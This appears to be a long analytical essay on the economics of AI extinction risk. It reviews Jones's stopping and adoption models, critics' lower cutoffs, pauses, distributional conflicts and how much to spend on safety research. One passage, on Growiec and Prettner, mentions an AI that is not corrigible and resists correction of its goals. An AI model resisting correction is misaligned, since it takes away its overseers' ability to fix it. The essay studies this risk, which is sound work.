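Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and time preference drop out because they scale the gain and the loss equally. Jones sets v at about 6 for the average American, since a value of a statistical life of $10 million spread over 40 remaining years is $250,000 a year, and consumption per person is about $40,000. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly hazard, the ratio of growth to hazard, g/h, is 10, so society should run the AI until a year of life is worth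 ten years of consumption.

How long that takes depends on how quickly v rises with income. Being alive gets better as people get richer. The utility of a 1 percent rise in consumption, meanwhile, stays the same if η = 1 and halves with every doubling of consumption if η = 2. Setting today's consumption at 1 and choosing the constant in the utility function so that v starts at 6 gives

v = 6 + ln c if η = 1, v = 7c − 1 if η = 2, and v = 6.5c² − 0.5 if η = 3.

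For v to reach 10, ln c has to rise by 4 if η = 1, which takes a 55-fold increase in consumption. If η = 2, consumption only has to rise by 57 percent.

| η | Years of AI at h = 1% | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk | Years of AI at h = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

At a hazard of 2 percent, g/h is 5, and a year of life is already worth 6. Running the AI is a bad bargain from the first day, and growth would only make it worse. The break-even hazard is 10 percent divided by 6, or 1.67 percent, whatever the value of η. Jones calls the hazards of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up," so the values between them matter too. His formula gives the following results for 10 percent growth:

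| Hazard per year | Years of AI, η = 1 | Total risk, η = 1 | Years of AI, η = 2 | Total risk, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 1.25% | 20 | 22% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 1.67% or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With log utility, a safer AI leads society to take a larger total risk, because society keeps the AI running much longer. As the hazard approaches zero, the total risk approaches 63 percent. With η = 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4 percent, whatever the hazard and the growth rate. At η = 2 and a 1 percent hazard, running the AI for the optimal 4.5 years raises expected welfare by only 1.4 percent, while running it for 40 years, the optimum under log utility, would lower expected welfare by 22 percent. Someone unsure about η therefore has much more to lose by running the AI too long than by never starting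 it.

All this depends on v rising with income. If the VSL rose more slowly than income, as in the estimates Martin and Pindyck cite, v would fall as people got richer, and a society with good reason to start the AI would never have a reason to stop it.

### Growth without AI, and pauses

In the stopping model, growth ends for good when society turns the AI off, which makes AI look better than it is. Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, assumed instead that the economy grows at 2 percent a year without AI, and let the extinction risk arrive year by year. With η just above 1, the optimal length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15. In some other cases, a planner would start the AI in Jones's version but not in Houlden's.

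Allowing for ordinary growth weakens the case for AI, because only the extra 8 percentage points of growth count as a benefit and extinction destroys a future that would have been richer even without AI. With η = 2 and a 2 percent discount rate, starting the AI is worthwhile only if the annual extinction risk is below about 0.6 percent, compared with 1.67 percent in Jones's version.

Houlden also allowed society to wait. In these examples, AI brought 30 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, and a six-month pause lowered the hazard to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause's effect on welfare ranged from a loss of about 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.27 percent. It raised welfare only when η was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the hazard to 0.9 percent.

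When society could choose how long to wait, the original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years for low values of η, and the longer pause lowered the hazard from 1 to 0.27 percent. More risk-averse planners did not pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code behind these results had found local optima instead of the best choice overall, and that new code gives pauses above zero. So the original results are not evidence that cautious societies should skip the pause. They also depend on the assumption that waiting makes AI safer, which Houlden doubts unless people invest in safety during the pause.

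### A single decision to adopt

In Jones's adoption model, society can either keep growing at 2 percent a year or adopt an AI that immediately kills everyone with probability p and otherwise raises growth permanently. Jones calculates the highest p at which adoption is still worthwhile, which doesn't require guessing the yearly hazard.

People die of ordinary causes at a rate m and are born at a rate b, so the planner discounts future utility at a net rate r = ρ − b + m. Jones sets ρ − b at 1 percent and m at 1 percent, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years, so r is 2 percent. With today's consumption set to 1 and η above 1, welfare is

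W = ū/r − 1 / [(η − 1)(r + (η − 1)g)],

where ū is the ceiling on utility. The first term is what welfare would be if everyone always lived at the ceiling. The second is the shortfall because people are not infinitely rich. The highest acceptable risk is

p* = 1 − (W without AI) / (W with AI).

When η = 2, ū is 7 and the first term is 350. Without AI the shortfall is 25, so W is 325. With 10 percent growth the shortfall is 8.3, so W is 341.7, and p* is 4.9 percent. Jones also considers a singularity, in which consumption instantly becomes infinite, and an AI that halves ordinary death rates.

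| η | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, death rates halved | Singularity, death rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

### Infinite wealth under a ceiling

At η = 2, ordinary growth of 2 percent a year already gives people 93 percent of the welfare they would have with unlimited wealth from today, so a singularity would add only the remaining 7 percent. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from Stanford's SIEPR, Jones says that 10 percent growth "would be just as good as a singularity."

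If η is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound, so infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this implication unappealing and notes that economists have mostly used values of η above 1.

The ceiling is an assumption about the future. Houlden relays an objection from the economist Philip Trammell that new products may raise it. A thousand years ago, no amount of money could buy antibiotics, just as no amount today can buy whatever AI might invent. If AI raised the ceiling by just 10 percent, the acceptable risk for a singularity at η = 2 would rise from 7.1 to 15.6 percent. If AI doubled the ceiling, the acceptable risk would be 54 percent. Estimates of the VSL don't show how far the ceiling might move, because they come from people choosing among today's products. Jones's caution at η = 2 therefore depends much more on the assumption that AI will give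 people more of what they can already buy than on how fast it does so.

### Why longer lives escape diminishing returns

Halving death rates raises the acceptable extinction risk far more than infinite wealth does. At a discount rate of r = 2 percent, one unit of utility a year has a present value of 50. If mortality m falls from 1 to 0.5 percent, r falls to 1.5 percent and the present value rises to 66.7. A 25 percent chance of losing everything reduces it to 50 again. Before discounting, an extra year at age 150 adds as much utility as one at age 50, whereas each doubling of wealth at η = 2 adds only half as much as the one before. Jones says that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units," since both change the chance of being alive.

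In Jones's model, once AI lengthens lives, faster growth adds little to the extinction risk worth accepting. At η = 2, an AI that halved death rates without raising growth would justify a 26 percent risk, and one that also raised growth to 10 percent would justify 29 percent.

Medical gains much smaller than a halving of death rates, which would double life expectancy to 200 years, also raise the acceptable risk. In the same model with 10 percent growth and η = 2, a 10 percent cut in death rates doubles the acceptable risk to 9.7 percent, and a 25 percent cut raises it to 17 percent. If death rates stayed the same for twenty years and then halved, the acceptable risk would be 23 percent. AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 and 10 percent. At η = 2, faster growth alone would not justify even a 5 percent risk, but growth combined with a 10 percent cut in death rates would almost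 justify a 10 percent risk.

These figures assume that the whole improvement in health comes from the dangerous AI. If medicine would have cut death rates by a quarter without that AI, the 29 percent figure falls to 18 percent. If safer, more specialized AI systems could find the same cures, longer lives would be no reason to accept the risk from the more dangerous kind.

### More life or more people

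Jones holds the birth rate fixed when death rates fall, so the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. The 29 percent can therefore be the acceptable risk for someone who counts only their own life, discounts it at 1 percent a year, and values the prospect of living to 200. It can also be the acceptable risk for a planner who adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live and values the larger population. If births fell along with deaths and left population growth unchanged, this planner's r would stay at 2 percent, and the acceptable risk would go back to 4.9 percent even though everyone lived twice as long.

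Jones checks the assumption with a simpler example, in which the same number of people are born every year, everyone has the same fixed lifespan and nobody discounts the future. Doubling the lifespan doubles the population, and a planner who maximizes total welfare would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent in exchange. So a high cutoff doesn't require endless population growth, but the planner is still taking the risk to get a larger population.

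Total welfare has no diminishing returns to population, so a planner who maximizes it will accept very large risks for more people, however they come about. With a singularity and η = 2, the acceptable risk rises in a straight line with population growth:

| Extra population growth due to AI, per year | Acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| 0.5 points | 30% |
| 1 point | 54% |
| 1.5 points | 77% |
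| 2 points | any risk short of certainty |

Houlden mentions settling other planets and creating digital minds as ways AI could add people. In the stopping model, if the population grows at rate n while the AI is on, the rule becomes v = g/(h − n). With a 1 percent hazard, 10 percent growth and η = 2, population growth of 0.5 percent a year means society keeps the AI on for 11 years instead of 4.5, and the total risk rises from 4 to 10 percent. If n is at least as high as h, society should never turn the AI off. A planner of this kind would also keep accepting 50-50 gambles between extinction and slightly more than doubling total welfare, although the chance of surviving ten of them is less than 1 in 1,000.

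A planner can avoid this by giving less weight to population size. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Growiec and Prettner, has a parameter for this weight that runs from 0, where only average welfare matters, to 1, where total welfare does. If r before AI is kept at 2 percent, setting the parameter to one half would lower Jones's 29 percent to 17 percent, and setting it to 0 would lower it to 4.9 percent.

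The choice matters most to people who hardly discount the future. Jones lowers ρ − b to −0.45 percent, so that r is 0.55 percent without AI. For a singularity that doesn't change death rates, with η = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction destroys a longer future. If the AI also halves death rates, r drops to 0.05 percent and the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. Jones concludes that longtermism can favor large gambles, but this is true only of longtermists who value a larger population. Those who care about humanity's survival and the quality of people's lives, but not the number of people, would still accept only a 3.1 percent risk.

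### Much lower cutoffs from the same kind of model

Growiec and Prettner calculate cutoffs far below Jones's. They compare 1.75 percent growth without AI with 30 percent growth with it, at a 3 percent discount rate. With η = 1.5, the value they prefer, a planner should reject any immediate extinction risk above 0.28 percent. With η = 2, the cutoff is about 0.001 percent.

Most of the gap comes from how Growiec and Prettner value life. Jones matches utility to the VSL, but they measure consumption as a multiple of a subsistence minimum and give people at that minimum the same utility as the dead. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum, so for someone who consumes $47,000 a year, the minimum would be one dollar a year. When η is above 1, utility has a ceiling, and this ratio puts people today very close to it. A year of life is then extremely valuable,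 and further growth is almost worthless.

| η | Their highest acceptable risk | Value of a year of life this implies | Acceptable risk if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 years of consumption | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 years | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 years | 8% |

The last column keeps their growth and discount rates but uses Jones's value of life. At η = 1.5, this makes the acceptable risk more than fifty times higher. Their conclusion that a planner should reject AI unless it is almost perfectly safe therefore depends on a value of life that no study of people's choices supports.

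Their stronger criticism is that Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk at the moment of adoption, when an AI that seems safe at first could cause extinction decades later. They worry particularly about an AI that is not corrigible, meaning it resists correction when its goals turn out to be wrong. They find that, at η = 1.5, AI growth would be worth certain extinction only if the extinction came at least 196 years after AI took control. With Jones's value of life, the minimum falls to about 63 years.

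A permanent extinction risk is worse than one that ends quickly. In Jones's adoption model with η = 2 and 10 percent growth, a permanent extinction hazard of only 0.1 percent a year, roughly what Ord's estimate for AI implies, cancels the benefit of adoption. If the AI also halves ordinary death rates, people could accept a permanent hazard of up to 0.6 percent a year.

Growiec and Prettner also answer Jones's result on mortality. They treat the benefit as a fall in extinction risk from other causes and say that AI might raise that risk instead, for example by designing pathogens. Humanity would probably survive natural hazards alone for at least a few hundred thousand years, so AI can reduce the risk from them only slightly compared with the danger it adds. This is a good answer for a planner who cares only about humanity's survival, but not for people who expect to die of cancer or heart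 disease, since their own yearly risk of death is thousands of times higher than the natural risk of extinction.

### Rich and poor

Jones points out that people with the same η but different incomes should disagree about AI. In the stopping model with 10 percent growth, a 1 percent hazard and η = 2, each person wants the AI to stop when their own consumption reaches about $63,000 a year.

| Consumption today | Value of a year of life | Years of AI they would choose | Total risk |
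|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.5 | 11.4 | 11% |
| $40,000 | 6 | 4.5 | 4% |
| $80,000 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

With log utility, income matters much less, and the same three people would choose 47, 40 and 33 years. According to SIEPR, Jones has suggested that poorer countries might tolerate more risk than the United States, since an extra thousand dollars is worth more to a poor person.

The direction of this result is plausible, but the model can't be used to calculate numbers for the poorest people. At η = 2, anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year has negative utility, which in the model means they are worse off than the dead. Billions of people live on less than that. Jones cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that v should probably never be below 1, because people would give up a year's consumption to be alive to consume anything at all. At η = 2, v is below 1 for anyone who consumes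 less than about $11,400 a year.

Jones told SIEPR that very risk-tolerant entrepreneurs building AI might take gambles that the average person would refuse. Growiec and Prettner make the same point about political leaders and the heads of AI companies, and add that competition may push them into taking such gambles.

Jones also assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. The stopping rule can be applied to one person's consumption growth too, and at a 1 percent hazard the average American's consumption must grow by at least 6 percent a year for them to gain anything from AI. If the economy grew by 10 percent a year but most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, most people could lose from a policy that looked worthwhile on average.

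Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models this conflict. A typical household can buy shares in listed AI companies but not the private stakes of founders and early investors. In one example, a singularity raises total consumption by half. It has a 30 percent chance of also halving the household's share, which would leave the household 25 percent poorer, and a 70 percent chance of raising that share from 70 to 100 percent. The household can block AI at a permanent cost of 1 percent of its consumption. With η = 10, it blocks AI even though the good outcome is more than twice as likely. If it could buy the private stakes and insure itself, it would let AI go ahead.

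AI agents generated most of the paper, and Chen warns in the preface that its proposition about blocking AI is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk. The model lacks Jones's constant, so extinction counts as an improvement. Without extinction risk, the bad outcome outweighs the good one only if η is above about 5, even when blocking AI is free. In this example, a household could therefore rationally block AI that makes society richer overall, but only if its risk aversion is above the usual range of 2 to 5.

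Chen's result on government transfers doesn't depend on the faulty proposition. Suppose a singularity makes the economy ten times larger but cuts the household's share to a twentieth of what it was, so its consumption halves. A 30 percent tax on AI owners' consumption, paid to the household, would raise the household's consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even if the government wasted 27 percent of the money. Transfers on that scale would bring the growth most people receive closer to the growth in Jones's models, but they wouldn't reduce the shared extinction risk.

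## Jones on how much to spend on reducing the risk

In Jones's earlier models, society can refuse AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, he assumes that companies will build it and works out what share of GDP people should spend on making it safer. Incomes grow whatever people decide, and people choose only how much consumption to give up now for a better chance of surviving.

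### The Covid comparison

Jones starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people stayed home and businesses closed. He argues that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if the danger from AI is at least as large.

The comparison is suggestive but weak. The 0.3 percent is the share of people who died despite the precautions, so it doesn't measure the risk avoided by giving up output. And, as Jones concedes, nobody chose 4 percent as the right amount. Robert Hall, Jones and Peter Klenow had tried to calculate the right amount in *Trading Off Consumption and Covid-19 Deaths* (2020). Using an early estimate of 0.44 percent mortality, they found that society would pay 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

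That is less than the usual value of a statistical life implies. If a life is valued at $10 million and η = 2, people would pay about 44 percent of a year's consumption to remove a 0.44 percent risk of death. Age probably explains much of the difference, since Covid mostly killed old people, who had fewer years to lose. Extinction would kill people of all ages, so a given death rate from AI would be a larger loss than the same rate from Covid.

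The VSL gives a more direct starting point, since it implies that removing a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 per person. But that is the value of removing the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do at any price.

### The best share of income

Suppose each person has an income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x. The one-time extinction risk p(x) falls as spending rises. Survivors go on to enjoy future utility V, discounted to the present. Spending is at its best level when one more dollar costs as much utility as it brings:

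u′(c) = −p′(x) × V.

The left side is the utility of a dollar of consumption today. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by everything survivors stand to enjoy. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u′(c) gives

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

In this section, s is the share of income spent on safety, whereas earlier sections used it for the VSL multiple. Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of remaining life is V/[c × u′(c)], which converts utility into years of current consumption.

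For a rough answer, Jones picks a low number for each factor. He sets effectiveness at 0.01, so that doubling the spending would only cut a 1 percent risk to 0.993 percent. He sets the risk at 1 percent. A $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. The result is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

The effectiveness of spending isn't fixed, because the first dollars can remove more risk than later ones. Jones therefore assumes that spending can eliminate only part of the risk, and that each extra year's worth of GDP removes the same fraction of the removable risk that is left. In his baseline, the risk is 1 percent and arrives after ten years. Half of it is removable, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, cutting the total risk from 1 to 0.75 percent (Jones's slides, August 2025).

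Jones sets η at 2 and time preference at 1 percent, and gives no weight to future generations. The average American is now about 40 and has 40 years left to live, but will have 30 left by the time the danger arrives. Together with discounting, this lowers the value of remaining life from 180 to about 120 years of consumption.

The formula then recommends spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. Jones also changes one assumption at a time:

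| Change from the baseline | Share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Four fifths is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
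| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Modest weight on future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can raise or lower the amount people should spend. If spending barely reduces the risk, they should spend less, but if it reduces the risk a great deal, they can also stop sooner. For the last row, Jones adds one future generation the size of today's population and values each life in it at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, which triples the value that extinction would destroy.

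Jones then runs the model 10 million times with random inputs. The risk ranges from 0 to 2 percent, the share of it that can be removed from 0 to 100 percent, and the share of that removable part that spending a year's GDP would remove from 0 to 99 percent. A life is worth $5 million to $15 million, and the danger arrives in 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. Fewer than 2 percent of the runs fall in between, so it is almost always best to spend either a lot or nothing.

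Average optimal spending rises to 18.4 percent with the same modest weight on future people, and to 20.7 percent if the risk can be as high as 10 percent. Optimal spending is still zero in 15 percent of runs in the first version and 13 percent in the second.

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys too little. Jones's approximate condition is

(share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes) × (years until the danger) × (WTP) < 1,

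where WTP is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline it is 0.5 percent of 120, or 0.6. The left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If money were five times less effective, the left side would be 0.6 and people should spend nothing. The same goes for a risk of 0.1 percent.

### Ten years of spending at the price of one

The baseline recommendation conflicts with the value of life that Jones starts from. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. The spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even removing the whole 1 percent risk would be worth only $100,000.

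The cause is a mismatch of units. Jones's model treats the ten years before the danger as a single period, and s is the share of income that people give up throughout it. The value of remaining life should therefore be in units of ten years' consumption, which makes it about 12. Jones uses 120, which is the value in units of one year's consumption. As a result, the calculation includes the safety from ten years of spending but only one year of the cost.

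The condition for spending nothing has the same problem, and it should not depend on the number of years. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP would remove half of a risk whose full removal is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. Each dollar spent would therefore return benefits worth 30 cents, so people should spend nothing.

With a ten-year deadline, counting the full cost has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The last column of this table includes that correction and otherwise uses Jones's baseline assumptions.

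| Extinction risk without spending | Jones's formula, share of GDP per year | With all ten years of cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 3% | 27.4% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. At AI researchers' median estimates of 5 and 10 percent, optimal spending in the corrected model is still 8 to 16 percent of GDP. The model doesn't support heavy spending against a 1 percent risk unless money is more effective at reducing the risk than Jones assumes.

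By a rough calculation, the optimal spending would be zero in about five of every six simulation runs, instead of one in three. If the risk can be as high as 10 percent, it would be zero in about half. The rough case still gives 1.8 percent of one year's GDP, but as a total. Spread over ten years, that is about $56 billion a year.

*The Economics of p(doom)* gives a much larger figure for small risks, at least 10 percent of consumption a year. But that is what people would be willing to pay to eliminate the risk completely, and the value of life in its model is far above the value of a statistical life.

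### What a dollar of safety buys

Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar removes. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) called this "a tricky question" and said he didn't know whether there were really things to spend $100 billion on. He suggested giving safety researchers more computing power and favoring narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, over general ones.

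Jones's baseline assumes that the first dollars spent do little to reduce the risk. Spending $100 billion a year for ten years, or $1 trillion in all, lowers it from 1 percent to 0.989 percent. That reduction is worth about $1,100 to each American but costs about $3,000 per person. Shulman and Thornley cautiously assumed that $400 billion would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which makes each dollar more than twenty times as effective as in Jones's baseline. Their program was mostly for pandemics, so it is not direct evidence about AI, but the gap between the two assumptions shows how uncertain the effect of spending is.

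Under Jones's formula, the second trillion dollars removes almost as much risk as the first. Returns on research usually fall faster than that, because sensible funders start with the most promising projects. If the first trillion dollars cut the risk by 0.03 percentage points, or about 1 in 3,300, it would pay for itself counting only American lives. That seems achievable if the danger is real and researchers can do anything about it. A large budget could therefore be worthwhile even against a 1 percent risk, but justifying it requires knowledge of safety research, which can't be derived from the VSL.

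Running 10 million simulations doesn't remove this ignorance, because their average mostly reflects the ranges Jones put in. Jones gives every level of effectiveness from 0 to 99 percent the same chance, so on average spending a year's GDP removes about half of the removable risk. Someone who thought a few billion dollars would solve the problem, or that no amount would, could accept every other input and get a very different average. Raising the highest possible risk from 2 to 10 percent multiplies the average recommended spending by two and a half. The simulations are useful for finding which assumptions matter.

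*Future-proofing*, a 2025 New York Times column reprinted in the Indian newspaper DT Next, points out that a high risk is no reason to spend if nothing can reduce it. In Jones's model, people who are certain to face a danger they can't reduce should enjoy their income.

Turning money into research also takes time. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which mostly covers 2022 and 2023, put the full cost of a safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic at roughly $600,000 a year. At that price, $100 billion would employ about 167,000 people for a year. The overview estimated that the largest company safety team had 10 to 40 people. It also describes a debate over whether the field was shorter of talent or money. Donors can raise money quickly. Researchers take years to train and good mentors are even scarcer, but more money would pay for more training.

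Far more money could be spent on computing power than on salaries, but a sudden increase in demand would raise chip prices, and hiring experienced researchers away from other AI work would raise wages. In Jones's model, which has no such limits, a dollar buys as much safety in the first year as in the tenth. In practice, a sensible budget would probably start smaller than his average and grow as researchers learned what worked.

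### Who pays and who benefits

The model treats the country as one decision-maker. Everyone pays the same share, and the risk depends on the total. A person acting alone would pay the full cost of a contribution but get only about 1/330,000,000 of the benefit to Americans, so voluntary giving would fall far short of the best amount.

Jones weighs American spending against the American lives it could save, so his case doesn't depend on other governments helping or on the United States being generous. But the spending would protect some 8 billion people. Most governments would do better to let the United States pay, because a country with the same income per person and a tenth of the population would get a tenth of the benefit from each dollar, and the risk would have to be ten times higher before spending made sense for it.

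American spending might also do little to reduce the risk from a dangerous system built in another country. The model represents this as a smaller removable share of the risk. Cutting that share from a half to a fifth reduces Jones's original recommendation from 15.8 to 5.9 percent. When all ten years of cost are counted, the same change raises the risk at which spending becomes worthwhile from 2.4 to 5.9 percent.

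AI companies have weaker incentives than governments to reduce the risk. A 1 percent extinction risk represents a loss of about $33 trillion to Americans, but for a company with 5,000 employees, the loss to its own staff is only about $500 million. Jones compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. The head of each company may prefer that everyone slow down, but reasons that the others will race anyway and that it is better to have a careful company among them.

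### What people spend now

The software engineer Stephen McAleese estimated from grant databases that in 2024 the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI. Spending has risen quickly since then. The figures in *AI safety funder bulletin*, compiled in mid-2026, add up to about $550 million in donations for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 figure comes from one donor, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

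The $1.8 billion is a forecast, based partly on announced plans and partly on doubling what one adviser directed in the first half of the year. It counts some money twice, when one fund gives to another. It also leaves out spending by governments and by AI companies' own safety teams. Governments seem to add little so far. The British government's AI Security Institute reports that total support for its Alignment Project, an international research fund, has reached £27 million.

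Company spending on safety is harder to judge. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimated it at $32 million a year in 2023 by multiplying the size of four safety teams by the cost of an employee. That estimate is far out of date, and it is unclear what counts as safety spending. For example, OpenAI invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers, as safety research, but it also made chatbots much more useful. In his 2025 talk, Jones guessed that all the companies and other funders together spent perhaps $1 billion.

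| Yearly spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Expected donations, 2026 | $1.8 billion | 0.006% |
| Jones's rough case, spread over ten years | $56 billion | 0.18% |
| The sum Jones calls easy to justify | $100 billion | 0.3% |
| 1 percent of GDP | $310 billion | 1% |

If companies and governments together spent ten times as much as donors, the total would be about $20 billion, only about a third of the rough case. The gap between actual spending and the amounts in the table is too wide for counting errors to explain. Whether it is underspending depends on the risk and on what the money would buy.

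### Jones's view in 2026 and a critic's objection

Jones has kept to his conclusion. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes him saying that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now," though he can't give an exact figure. In the slides for his May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), he describes $100 billion a year as easy to justify. He also calls the calculation from the VSL incomplete because it leaves out how effective the spending would be.

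In a podcast transcribed by McDowell (2026), Jones said he was probably more worried than a year earlier. He compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, so AI has to automate nearly every task before growth speeds up much, which could take decades. A disaster needs only one broken link, such as an attack on the electricity grid, and could come much sooner. An earlier danger strengthens the case for spending somewhat, because people would lose more years of life. With the full cost counted, moving the deadline from ten years to five lowers the risk at which spending becomes worthwhile from 2.4 to 1.9 percent.

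Jones took leave from Stanford to become a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic on June 30, 2026, according to *AI与我们的经济未来* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese translation of his latest essay. The 2025 paper and the comments quoted here predate this.

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarizes Jones's paper on an online forum. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) A reader objected that the money could be better spent elsewhere, since the best health charities save a life for about $5,000, or about 1/2,000 of the value of a statistical life (VSL). Impatient_Longtermist agreed but thought that Jones was addressing policymakers, who use the VSL for everything from roads to pollution and count the lives of their own citizens.

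That is a fair answer for a government, but a donor can give to either cause. At $5,000 a life, a billion dollars saves 200,000 people. Since extinction would kill 8 billion, spending the same billion on AI safety would save as many on average if it lowered the risk of human extinction by 1 in 40,000. Jones's baseline effectiveness is more than 200 times too low for that, and Shulman and Thornley's is about ten times too low. Only unusually good safety projects would therefore beat the best health charities, unless the donor also cares about future generations. AI safety compares less well as budgets grow and funders run out of their best projects.

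Jones suggests funding safety research with a tax on the chips that companies use to train AI. The tax would be about ten times the price of the chips, because companies want them so badly that a 10 percent tax probably wouldn't change much. He thinks China might accept a similar tax if outside inspectors could verify that both countries were collecting it. A tax that large would also slow AI down, so people would wait longer for cures and higher incomes.

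## Models in which the price of safety is delay

Delay is a side effect of Jones's chip tax, but in some other models it is the main sacrifice people make for safety. What people gain by forgoing growth depends on where the danger comes from.

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

State risk builds up with every year a society spends at a given level of technology. Nuclear weapons, for example, could cause a catastrophe in any year even if nobody invents anything new. Step risk comes from the move to a new level, as when a company trains a more capable AI system whose behavior nobody yet knows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the distinction in *Superintelligence*, and Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk", as Binder (2021) notes in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*.

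Suppose AI has to pass through ten more levels before it becomes safe. Each year at any level carries a 0.2 percent risk of extinction, and each advance carries another 0.5 percent. Because these risks are small, the total risk is roughly their sum.

| Path | State risk | Step risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level a year | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| One level every two years | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| One level every two years, and research halves the risk of each advance | 4% | 2.5% | 6.5% |
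| Stop for good after five levels | 0.2% a year, forever | 2.5% | 7% by year 23, and rising |

Halving the speed doubles the state risk, because society spends twice as long at each level, but it doesn't change the step risk, because society still makes the same ten advances. The slower path is safer only if researchers use the extra ten years to bring the risk of each advance below 0.3 percent. A society that stops halfway keeps whatever dangerous technology it already has, whereas in Jones's stopping rule, turning the AI off ends the danger.

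### Growth that pays for its own safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself. They first consider only state risk, the hazard of being at a given level of technology. If the yearly hazard never falls toward zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed, but if it eventually does, faster progress shortens the time spent at dangerous levels. Permanent stagnation is the worst choice, because even a small hazard makes catastrophe certain if it lasts forever.

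That argument gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. Their second model supplies one, in which rich societies buy more safety. A society with technology A could consume A, but it consumes only a share x and gives up the rest to reduce the hazard:

h = h₀ × A^α × x^β.

Here h₀ is a constant, α measures how fast danger rises with technology, and β measures how fast it falls as people give up consumption. While people are poor, the best policy is to give up nothing, and the hazard rises. As people get richer, survival becomes more valuable relative to consumption, as in Jones's models. Eventually they start giving up consumption for safety, and the share of consumption they give up keeps growing. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, like pollution in the environmental Kuznets curve as countries develop.

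In the long run the hazard falls each year by

(β − α)(η − 1)/(β + η − 1) × g.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use α = 1, β = 2, η = 1.5 and technology growth of 2 percent a year. With these values, the hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year, and consumption grows by only 0.8 percent a year because the other 1.2 percentage points go to safety. So even in this model, which is favorable to growth, people eventually give up more than half of the consumption growth they could have had.

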